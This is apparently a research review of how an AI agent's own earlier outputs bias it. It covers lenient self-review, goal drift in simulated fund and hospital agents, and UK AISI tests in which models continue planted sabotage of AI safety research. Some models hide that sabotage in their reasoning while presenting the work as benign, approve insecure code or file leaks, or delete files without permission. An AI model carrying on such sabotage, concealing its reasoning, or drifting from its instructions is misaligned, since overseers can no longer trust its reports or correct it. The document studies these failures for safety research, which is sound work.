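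Many agents review their own work before submitting it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models are too lenient in these reviews. In the baseline, a model rated code or an action that the user presented in a new conversation. In the same-turn condition, it wrote the code and rated it in one reply. In the previous-turn condition, the code appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

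Tests can show which fixes to real software problems work. To measure how well the ratings separated working fixes from faulty ones, the team calculated the chance that a random working fix got a higher rating than a random faulty one. This was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.89 in the same-turn condition and 0.92 in the previous-turn condition. The model was rating its own work in all three, so a lack of ability can't explain the drop. Its ratings rose more for faulty fixes than for working ones, perhaps partly because working fixes already had high ratings and less room to rise.

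In the cross-model condition, models rated another model's fixes in the same formats and the score stayed at 0.99, so the position of the code alone did not cause the drop. Across pairs of models, the gap between the baseline and previous-turn ratings was largest when the same model wrote and rated the code. A test with prepared examples could therefore make a self-reviewing agent look more reliable than it would be in use.

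In one setting, where comments hidden in the code had tricked the model into writing an insecure fix, the model was five times as likely to approve the fix when reviewing it as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. For some risky computer actions, the bias also appeared when the model hadn't chosen the action, so the cross-model result for code doesn't hold in every setting.

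Telling a model in words that it had written the code changed its average rating by at most about half a point out of ten. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, seem at first to contradict this. To separate a model's opinion of itself from its preference for its own writing style, they had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 and then rate one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote none of the text, so there was no style to recognise.

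Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than the others. Much of this difference reflected the quality of the selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average advantage was 0.18 points. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same one or two scores reduced it to 0.003.

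The labels had a clearer effect. Describing a selection as the judge's own, rather than another language model's, raised its score by 0.43 points. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true. When the team repeated the test on research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.1, which doesn't fit simple self-praise.

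The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they found shifts of similar size. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range, and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues call the effect of wording small because asking a model to rate its own work in the same conversation changed its ratings much more.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

If the conversation causes the leniency, a review in a new session should work better. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five deliberate errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them in the session that had produced them, in that session for a second time, in a new session with the original request, or in a new session with only the finished text. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported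 errors that were real.

The fresh session with only the text scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A fresh session with the original request scored 23.8%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and chance could easily explain the 1.5-point gap between that and the fresh session with only the text. The result therefore supports using a fresh session for a second review, but doesn't show that a fresh session beats a single self-review.

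Even this comparison has weaknesses. The model wrote its reviews in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, but the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have favoured either side. Song also excluded one of the three runs of the single self-review because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. With that run included, the fresh session would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

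The errors were also inserted deliberately, rather than made by the model as it wrote. In the code tests by Khullar and colleagues, models were most lenient towards work they had actually produced. A fresh session might therefore help more with an agent's real mistakes than it did with these inserted ones.

### Consistency or double counting?

Keeping to an earlier judgement can be reasonable. If a doctor examined a patient last week and no longer remembers the details, her written diagnosis is good evidence today. An agent is in the same position when its notes summarise a file it can no longer see, and a thinking model may be too if the harness has deleted its earlier reasoning. This could partly justify o1-preview's behaviour in the latitude test, since its first answer came from reasoning that may no longer have been visible to it.

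That justification does not apply to Gemma, which answered without reasoning and had the same question and knowledge both times. Its first answer was sampled at random from probabilities it could compute again, so seeing that answer should not have changed its confidence. With no advice and the first answer hidden, its final confidence was almost exactly right on average, but with the answer visible it was too high by 0.21 on a scale from zero to one.

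One explanation is that Gemma wanted to be consistent. Another is that it counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a model gives an answer a 75% chance of being right, and then hears that an independent source with 75% accuracy chose the same answer. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should rise to

(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9

If the model treats its own earlier answer as that independent source, its confidence rises by the same 0.15 without any new information. Gemma was right about 75% of the time, so counting the same evidence twice could explain much of its excess confidence. That part of the excess would come from an error in weighing evidence, not from a preference for consistency.

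Kumaran and colleagues tried to decide between such explanations by telling Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with Gemma changing the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. They conclude that a drive for self-consistency causes the bias. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while giving an exact figure for the adviser. A model that relied only on evidence would also have given less weight to an answer from a source of unknown quality. The result does rule out the explanation that Gemma simply favours any answer already in the transcript.

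A wish for consistency doesn't explain the label experiment well either. Judges gave the same bonus to selections falsely labelled as their own, and the transcript contained no earlier choice for them to be consistent with. They may have believed that their own selections tend to be good. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labelled as another model's but didn't raise them for selections labelled as its own.

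The code reviews are harder to explain as a use of evidence. If the effect came from knowing the author, telling the model that it wrote the code should have had about the same effect as showing the code in its earlier reply. A preference for consistency fits better. So does the tendency to continue a text in the way it began, since an assistant that submits a fix rarely criticises it in the next sentence. But that tendency should also have applied to another model's code in the same position, and for code it mostly didn't. The model must therefore have responded to something distinctive in its own work. Whether models can recognise their own text is a separate question.

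Asking a model how sure it is may not help decide between these explanations. Kumaran (2026) bases the title claim of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* on a two-stage test in which models could decline to answer.

A better experiment would keep the earlier answer the same and separately vary the source named in the prompt and the accuracy attributed to it. A model that uses answers as evidence would give more weight to an answer from another, accurate source than to its own unreliable first attempt, while one biased towards consistency would favour its own answer even after being told it was a guess. In the booking agent's case, marking the note about the fare as unchecked would help only if the agent had been relying on it as evidence.

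## Can past actions outweigh the stated goal?

An agent's transcript records its actions as well as its claims. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and the agent spends twenty steps comparing only direct flights. The user didn't ask for a direct flight, but the transcript now looks like that of an agent searching for one. If the agent then books a direct flight when a cheaper one with a stop was available, its earlier actions have outweighed the instruction.

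In goal drift, an agent's actions gradually depart from the goal that its user or developer set. It is hard to measure in ordinary work, where one action can serve several goals, so the main experiments use an artificial task in which every action serves either the right goal or the wrong one.

### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage the portfolio of a simulated hedge fund. Each step covers a quarter of a year, in which the agent reads news and growth forecasts, can look up companies' emissions, and buys and sells stocks. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions at the top of the transcript, gives the agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The high-growth stocks are not the low-emission ones, so each purchase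 serves one goal and works against the other.

In some runs, the agent received news articles and stakeholder emails that contained arguments for the other goal but never an order to change. In others, the system prompt instructed the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a means to its real one. For example, it had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, notice for itself when that happened, and then cut emissions. By then it had a long record of buying high-growth stocks, which had been the correct choice until that point.

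The team compared each test run with an undisturbed run, in which the agent had only its system prompt and no earlier holdings:

drift through actions = on-goal share of spending in the undisturbed run − on-goal share of spending in the test run

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into on-goal stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. A separate score for drift through inaction measures how much more of the final portfolio is still in stocks from the earlier phase.

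Under pressure alone, a prompt that merely stated the goal led to drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other completely nearly eliminated the drift. Arike and colleagues suggest that copying helps here, because an agent that starts out buying the right stocks can stay on its goal by repeating itself.

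After a switch, an agent that repeats its earlier actions moves away from its goal. All four models drifted more when the first phase was longer, even with the emphatic prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, some of which had first phases of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. It was only slightly slow to sell old stocks in the hardest condition.

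Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly all its new money into the right stocks, but it kept more of its old stocks as the first phase got longer. The agent applied the new goal to new decisions and left its old ones unchanged, which it could do without copying its earlier actions. The simulation repeatedly reminds the agent to invest its budget, whereas selling means reconsidering a decision it has already made.

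### Distance from the instruction, or a pattern to follow?

A longer first phase puts more text between the instruction and the decision and gives the model more examples of the other goal. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these two effects by replacing the first phase.

One test replaced the whole phase with a single user message that repeated one token until it was as long as the original exchange. Drift was much lower, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, and it hardly grew with length, so distance from the instruction alone is not enough to cause the drift. The test doesn't show what did cause it, because the replacement removed the agent's trades and reasoning, the tool results and the user's messages together. A repeated token is also unusually easy to ignore, so the instruction may stand out more against it than against 30 quarters of financial news.

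The other test kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written, along with the tool results, with sentences of random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would stop calling its tools and get the maximum drift score. Drift rose with the number of random sentences, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too.

This shows that a record of past replies can make a model depart from its instructions even if the replies are meaningless. But a high score here means that the agent failed to trade properly, while in the original experiment it traded competently for the wrong goal. A weak model could easily do badly at both for unrelated reasons. Most of the correlations between the two experiments were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, though they later name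 pattern-matching as the primary mechanism. A better test would keep the tool calls valid but make the earlier trades random, so the transcript had the usual form and length but no consistent goal to copy.

They also swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases drifted for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever history they were given.

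### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and followed up the swapped histories. They scored the state of the portfolio at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (on-goal holdings − off-goal holdings) / total budget

When the agent has invested all its money, this is the share held in off-goal stocks. An agent that has drifted can bring it back to zero by selling them.

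The system prompt set profit as the only goal, and for 30 quarters the simulated news and emails pushed the agents towards low emissions. GPT-4o-mini drifted from the profit goal, while GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

The team then had the newer models continue one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, for ten quarters under the same system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In one run, Qwen3-235B described a renewable energy company as a pivotal investment that reinforced "our commitment to sustainability". The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the drift better and usually identified the right goal, but had trouble bringing the portfolio back in line with it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently.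 For most of the other models, the outcome varied widely from run to run.

The models faced the same kind of pressure in their own runs and in the inherited one, so the difference must come from the history. But the histories differ in more than the earlier outputs attributed to the model. In the inherited run, the fund already owns the stocks that GPT-4o-mini bought, so the error persists in the environment, as in the grid experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues. Once an agent has drifted, the simulation also sends messages praising the fund's new direction, which the model receives as observations. Details of the GPT-4o-mini run may matter too, since every model continued the same one.

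Inherited drift was harder to correct after a longer history. In another version, the system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions until the fund met a target and then maximise profits. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and the first ten quarters of the second, and then a newer model took over. After a 16-quarter first phase, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably reached zero drift within ten quarters. After a 32-quarter first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

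### Knowing the goal without acting on it

In the 32-quarter version, most of the models that failed had identified the new goal correctly. They put each new quarterly budget into high-growth stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they already held.

The same thing happened when a model had built up the history itself. Three quarters after its goal switched to profit, Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its sole objective and named two old holdings as prime candidates for sale. It then kept both because it had "no explicit sell orders". The system prompt had told it to invest its entire budget, including earlier investments it could sell, in the stocks that suited the current phase.

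When Arike and colleagues asked each of the older models to state its goal at the end of a run, its answers matched its trades. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, named a wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. For the newer models, however, asking for the goal would be a poor check for drift, because an agent can answer correctly while most of its portfolio still serves the old goal.

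### Reversing the goal in a model's own run

Menon and colleagues suspected that a model would follow a history more closely if it had produced that history itself, since other researchers had found that models can recognise and favour their own text. To test this, they ran each model for 15 quarters with profit as its goal, changed the goal to low emissions, and let the same model continue for ten more quarters. They counted a model as having adopted the new goal if its average drift from the profit goal over those ten quarters exceeded 0.8. The models nearly always followed one goal or the other completely.

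The team made the change by editing the system prompt at the top of the transcript, without adding a message to announce it. The edited transcript therefore shows an agent whose only goal is to cut emissions but which has spent 15 quarters doing the opposite.

The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably and immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. In one run, standard Claude ranked the available stocks by growth, noted that it already owned the best three, and put the whole budget into two of them, even though its only instruction was to minimise emissions. The thinking version usually switched. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It blamed itself for trades that had been correct when it made them, which suggests that it took both the instruction and the history at face value and gave priority to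 the instruction.

This is stronger evidence than the takeover about the effect of an agent's own outputs, because the model wrote them itself, but it still doesn't isolate that effect. In the last ten quarters, the news and emails contained arguments for profit, so they pushed the agent in the same direction as its history. Menon and colleagues report results for pressure without such a history, but those agents had profit as their goal, and an agent with the emissions goal might have been easier to sway.

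The experiment also does not show that authorship matters, since no model read another model's trades under the same edited prompt. Contrary to what the team suspected, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued GPT-4o-mini's drift but easily abandoned its own earlier course. The two tests differ in length, direction and prompt, however, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Does obedience to the system prompt protect an agent?

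Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over a user's message when the two conflict. A model that follows this hierarchy might also be expected to resist drift. To test this link, Menon and colleagues set profit as the goal in the system prompt, added a user message telling the agent to minimise emissions, and recorded which instruction it followed over ten quarters.

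| Model | Recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift under pressure | Recovered after the 32-quarter phase | Adopted the reversed goal | Followed the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | Mostly | More than the standard version |
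| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | More than any but the GPT models |

"Yes" in the table means the model consistently showed the behavior. The two GPT models did well nearly everywhere, but the others did not. Qwen3-235B was among the best at following the system prompt and among the worst at resisting drift. The Gemini models usually sided with the user but immediately adopted a reversed goal.

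The weak link between the two tests' results makes sense if they measure different abilities. In the hierarchy test, the model reads two explicit orders and has to decide whose to follow. A history of purchases isn't an order from anyone, so a rule about whose orders come first doesn't apply to it. A model could rank the system prompt above every user and still copy its earlier trades.

### The emergency room

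The team repeated the main experiments in a simulated hospital, where the agent orders a queue of emergency patients. The system prompt told it to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while reports of deaths and complaints pushed it to put the sickest first. Drift is the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient comes first. For example, a queue with two insured and three uninsured patients has six such pairs. If the two types alternate, starting with an uninsured patient, three of the six pairs are in the wrong order and the drift is 0.5.

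Models recovered far better here. After taking over a drifted run from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. In the goal-switching version, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Without an inherited history, the models performed more erratically than in the stock simulation, and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 still drifted under pressure.

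Menon and colleagues think the models recovered better mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, though they also mention the length of the runs and the models' own values. Those values make drift hard to interpret here, because an agent that treats a dying patient before an insured one may be objecting to its instruction rather than losing track of it.

Another possible reason is that past mistakes have less effect in a hospital queue, because they disappear as doctors take patients off the list, while a stock stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it. If so, part of the inherited drift in the fund came from the stocks it already held, and a model reading the same transcript with an empty portfolio would have drifted less.

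### Continuing a run that has already gone wrong

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested whether an agent would continue serious misconduct that its transcript showed it had already begun. Its April 2026 paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. No model began to undermine the research unprompted.

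UK AISI then had a separate model write runs in which the agent had already started to do so. It cut these runs off at various points and gave them to the tested models to continue. A model could raise the problem and correct it, or actively carry on. Mythos Preview actively carried on in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

Newer figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes UK AISI's results for that model and reruns of several others.

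| Claude model | Carried on, April 2026 | Carried on, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5 | | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | | 0.1% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because the April tests used pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and UK AISI later reran them on the released versions with more realistic scenarios. In the July column, the rates for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, which came out less than two months apart, differ by a factor of more than a hundred. This suggests that a strong tendency to continue doesn't inevitably follow from a model's general ability. UK AISI didn't get to test the next Mythos model, 5.1, before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

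None of these models started such conduct on its own in the scenarios, so the planted history accounts for essentially all of it. The rate therefore doesn't estimate what the models would do in real use, where they may never encounter such a history. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, UK AISI gives several reasons why the tendency to continue still matters. A model might drift into misconduct by small steps, or because it initially misunderstood the user, and the tendency would then make the misconduct last. One misbehaving agent could also pass its transcript to others. Models that readily continue misconduct might be more likely to start it in some untested situation, but UK AISI says it is unclear whether such a link exists.

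UK AISI also compared the models' private reasoning with what they told the user, in cases where the planted history included reasoning about the misconduct and the model continued it. In the April tests, Mythos Preview's reasoning and stated output disagreed in 65% of these cases, for instance when it reasoned about undermining the work but presented the work as benign. The rate was 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In the June card, the rate was 69% for Mythos 5, 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are based on very few cases because those models rarely continued the misconduct.

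UK AISI doesn't know what causes the gap. If the planted run was already hiding its purpose, a model that followed that history closely would hide it too. But all these models could read the same kind of history, and most of them seldom did this. All of them could also tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so some may have done well partly because they recognised a test.

### Do models stick more closely to their own histories?

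The Mythos 5 card also describes a continuation test on real histories. Anthropic collected coding sessions in which Claude models had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before that action and let various models continue for up to eight actions.

In earlier tests of this kind, models were more likely to act destructively when the history was their own. Anthropic attributes this to how it selected the sessions, rather than to a tendency to continue a course of action. Suppose that two models each act destructively in 2% of sessions, but in different ones. If an experimenter tests both models only on sessions where the first acted destructively, the first will often do so again, because those situations tend to trigger that behavior in it. The second will still do so in only about 2% of them. The first model will then seem to be influenced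 by having written the history, even if neither model's behavior depends on who wrote it.

To reduce this bias, Anthropic gathered sessions from several models and averaged the results. The goal-reversal test avoids it because Menon and colleagues didn't pick runs in which a model had misbehaved. Any future comparison between a model's own drifted runs and another model's would have to account for this bias.

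### Could the history be a fair guide to the instruction?

Agents that follow their past actions rather than their instruction may be interpreting the instruction sensibly. Instructions are often vague, and people routinely work out what an employer wants from what the employer has accepted before. If an agent's transcript shows 30 quarters of low-emission purchases and no complaint from the fund, the agent might conclude that the fund wants profits within environmental limits.

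Some invented numbers show how strong this inference could be. Suppose the agent starts with a 20% belief that the fund would accept a low-emission portfolio, and that a fund which didn't accept it would object in any given quarter with probability 0.1. After 30 quarters without an objection,

P(fund accepts | no objection) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9^30) ≈ 0.86

In the simulation, the fund praises the new direction, which is stronger evidence than silence. The evidence in this calculation is the fund's response, not the agent's purchases. If the agent took its own purchases as a sign of what the fund wanted, it would be making the mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. To test whether an agent is interpreting the instruction or copying its earlier trades, an experimenter could keep every trade and either remove the praise or have the fund object. Only an agent that was interpreting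 the instruction should then go back to pursuing profit.

Some of the drift seems to come from vague wording. The original emphatic prompt told agents to use all of their "quarterly budget" for profit, which leaves it unclear whether they should also sell what they already own. Menon and colleagues noticed that agents would endorse the goal and still show some drift, so they added a sentence saying that the budget included earlier investments. GPT-5-mini then recovered fully and consistently from GPT-4o-mini's run, which it had not done before the change. The added sentence made little or no difference for most of the other models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more. The team points out that a model might also use an ambiguity to favour a goal it already preferred.

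Menon and colleagues used the clearer prompt for all their main results, so this ambiguity can't explain them. A sensible reading of the instruction can't explain the goal-reversal failures either, because the edited prompt told the agent to minimise emissions and ignore profits completely, and a history of buying the fastest-growing stocks contradicts that. A careful employee who noticed the conflict would have asked about it or at least mentioned it, but in the run described above, standard Claude ranked the stocks by growth as if the instruction had never changed.

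## What changes when an agent's earlier outputs are removed or shortened?

The fund manager that ranked stocks by growth after its goal had changed could not have copied its earlier trades if the harness had deleted them. Deleting an agent's earlier outputs can measure how much they mattered, and may also help when they do harm. A result can be enough for one of these purposes but not the other. If an agent does equally well with and without its earlier outputs, an engineer who wants cheaper prompts can delete them. But a researcher measuring how far the agent relied on them has learned much less, because the outputs may have had no effect, or they may have helped on some steps and done as much harm on others.

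### Removing replies from real conversations

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten rounds long, on subjects such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Four models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2) answered the user's later messages, once with the full history and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 read the conversation and two responses in random order, then judged which was better, or whether they tied, on quality and on staying on topic. One researcher scored 80 of these comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-5 about quality in 74.

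| What the model reads besides the new message | Comparable to full history on quality | Comparable on staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 models | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages, with a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is a generous standard. It includes cases where the full history won significantly more often, as long as the two confidence intervals were no more than ten percentage points apart. Still, the summaries and the last exchange did well with about an eighth of the text.

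The summaries also shortened the median response by about 25%. In one conversation, a user asked why a method for training neural networks divides by a certain quantity, and then whether this would slow the network down when it was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model wrote more than 11,000 characters that mostly answered the first question again. It answered the second question when given summaries instead, in a response a third as long.

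A judge that sees the chatbot's old replies may prefer a response that fits them, so Huang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a judge that saw only the user's messages. Placeholders then often did about as well as the full history. But that judge can't detect when a response contradicts the chatbot's earlier replies, so it may overrate models that no longer have them.

In the main test, the old replies came from the chatbots in the original conversations, so the models were reading other models' replies labeled as their own. When the team gave each model its own replies instead, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better answers with the replies than with placeholders. GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model did better without them, though the DeepSeek model did so only when the judge also read its private reasoning. Judged on final answers alone, it did slightly better with its replies.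 One plausible reason for the difference is that the original replies came from GPT-4 and other leading models, while a small model's own replies probably contain more mistakes.

### Why an unchanged average can hide help and harm

GPT-5 also sorted the users' later messages by how much they depended on what came before. It classified 36.4% as new, standalone requests, such as a question about calling one Python function inside another. Another 30.5% were follow-ups with concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java"), and 33.1% were follow-ups without it ("Reflect on your response"). Earlier replies made little difference on the new requests and helped most on the follow-ups. Even on follow-ups, the response written without the earlier replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

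An average over such a mixture can be written as

average effect of keeping the replies = (share of turns helped × average gain) − (share of turns harmed × average loss)

If an agent's earlier replies raise the score by 0.5 on 20% of turns and lower it by 0.4 on 25% of turns, the gains and losses each average 0.1 across all turns. They cancel, so the average effect is zero even though the replies changed the score on 45% of turns. An experiment that reports only the average can't distinguish this case from one where the replies never matter.

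In one of the conversations, the model's earlier code clearly made its later answer worse. A user asked for code that groups data using a method called UMAP, and three turns later wrote, "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. The model wrote a correct program when the old code was removed, but when the code was left in view, it carried over a distance setting from the UMAP version that caused a bug. Removing the code worked because the user's first messages still described the task, so the model could work out what "instead" referred to. If only the model's reply had contained that description, the model could not have understood the request after the reply was deleted.

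Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications or habits of style that carry over from an agent's earlier replies into later ones. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to detect it, they found it in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2, and at least once in 59 of 150 conversations. The most common form, with 39 cases, was keeping to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. Another 30 cases involved wrongly reused code, and 27 involved repeated false facts.

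To test whether the length of the history caused the pollution in these three groups of responses, the team replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated encyclopedia text or code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge no longer found any pollution. This is weaker evidence against length than it seems, because the judge checked for material carried over from earlier replies, and the replacement text left nothing relevant to carry over. An answer could be just as wrong and not count. The team had also selected responses that had already gone wrong, and some would probably have been right if GPT-5.2 had answered again from the original history. The length control by Li and colleagues is more convincing because they scored the answers rather than checking for carried-over material.

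Ideally, a harness would keep the earlier replies that help and remove those that harm. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, for each turn, whether GPT-5.2 would do better with its earlier replies. Its predictions were only moderately accurate, and no single feature of the conversation predicted the outcome reliably. Used as a filter, the classifier kept over 99% of the performance of the full history with 87% of the tokens, so it saved tokens but did little to reduce the harm from context pollution.

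### Keeping only the most recent turns

A sliding window is a cruder filter that shows the model only the last few turns. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, it weakened self-conditioning because old mistakes dropped out of the transcript.

The window works there because the next step needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. But it can't stop a cascade error, because the latest total stays in the window even when it is wrong. The experiment's scoring excluded such errors.

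If a window showed only the last 100 records of Serval's ledger, a model could still keep its counter, copy codes and add pairs of numbers, but it could not recognise a code that had last appeared 150 records earlier. A window is safe only if everything the next action depends on is in the window or in text that the harness always retains. That condition often holds for chat, where showing only the last exchange worked well. It fails when a user rules out flights before 9 a.m. in her first message and asks for a booking in her twelfth, unless the harness keeps her messages and drops only the agent's.

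### Guessing before the user has finished

The strongest evidence that a model's own replies can hurt its performance comes from tasks given in pieces. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete problems into fragments, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. As Huang and colleagues recount, all 15 models did substantially worse than when they received the same problem in one message. Laban and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models filling in missing details with assumptions and offering a final answer too early. The early answers stayed in the conversation, and the models recovered poorly when the missing facts arrived.

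Huang and colleagues repeated the test on their newer models with 103 mathematics problems. When the models could see their own earlier replies, they did about as badly as those in the original study. Replacing the replies with placeholders restored part of the lost performance. In one failure, flawed reasoning persisted for several rounds and led the model to conclude that the problem was impossible.

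In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recorded conversations in which Qwen2.5-7B received tasks in pieces. To measure the contribution of the model's earlier replies, they had it answer the last turn again with all those replies deleted and the user's messages unchanged.

| Task | Whole task in one message | In pieces, own replies visible | In pieces, own replies deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
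| Writing tool calls | 82.2% | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Mathematics | 89.1% | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 61.2% | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Programming | 84.8% | 74.4% | 79.9% |

The first column comes from a slightly different scoring procedure. The programming gain could be due to chance, but the gains on tool calls and mathematics are far too large for that. Performance on tool calls probably suffered most because the model made calls before it knew all the arguments, and each premature call stayed in the conversation.

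The replay does more than remove errors, however. It also shortens the transcript and puts the user's fragments next to each other, so they read almost like a single complete request, the format in which the model does best. The placeholders that Huang and colleagues used kept the fragments apart and still recovered part of the loss in mathematics, so the restored format is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Replacing the replies with ones that ask for the remaining details, instead of guessing them, would show how much of the harm came from the guesses.

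Zheng and colleagues then trained the model to be less affected by such replies. During training it holds a conversation in the usual way, with its own replies in the transcript. For a reply in the middle of the conversation, a slowly updated copy of the model reads only the user's messages and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The training reduces

divergence between P(token | user messages, own replies) and P_copy(token | user messages)

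averaged over the tokens of the reply. The model is thus pushed to respond as it would have done if it had never seen its earlier replies. For the final answer, the copy also reads the complete task in one piece. In about a fifth of training steps, the model practises on ordinary complete tasks so that it doesn't get worse at them.

After this training, the average score on tasks given in pieces rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while the score on tasks given in full fell from 79.3% to 78.6%. Reinforcement learning on correct answers reached only 55.2% on tasks given in pieces. Without the training on middle replies, the average was 61.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the other parts of the method. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved by a similar amount, but the models tested are small and fairly old.

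The model trained to respond as if its earlier replies were absent still reads its full history in use. For this kind of task, a harness could get much of the same benefit by deleting the replies. On tool calls, the untrained model scored 54.5% with its replies deleted, while the trained model scored 46.8% with its replies in view. In mathematics, scored the same way, the figures were 78.0% and 79.9%. Both methods benefit because the user's messages contain everything needed for the answer. Training could be more valuable than deletion for agents that have to read their own earlier work, but nobody has shown that a model trained this way would still use its replies when it should.

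### What an agent loses

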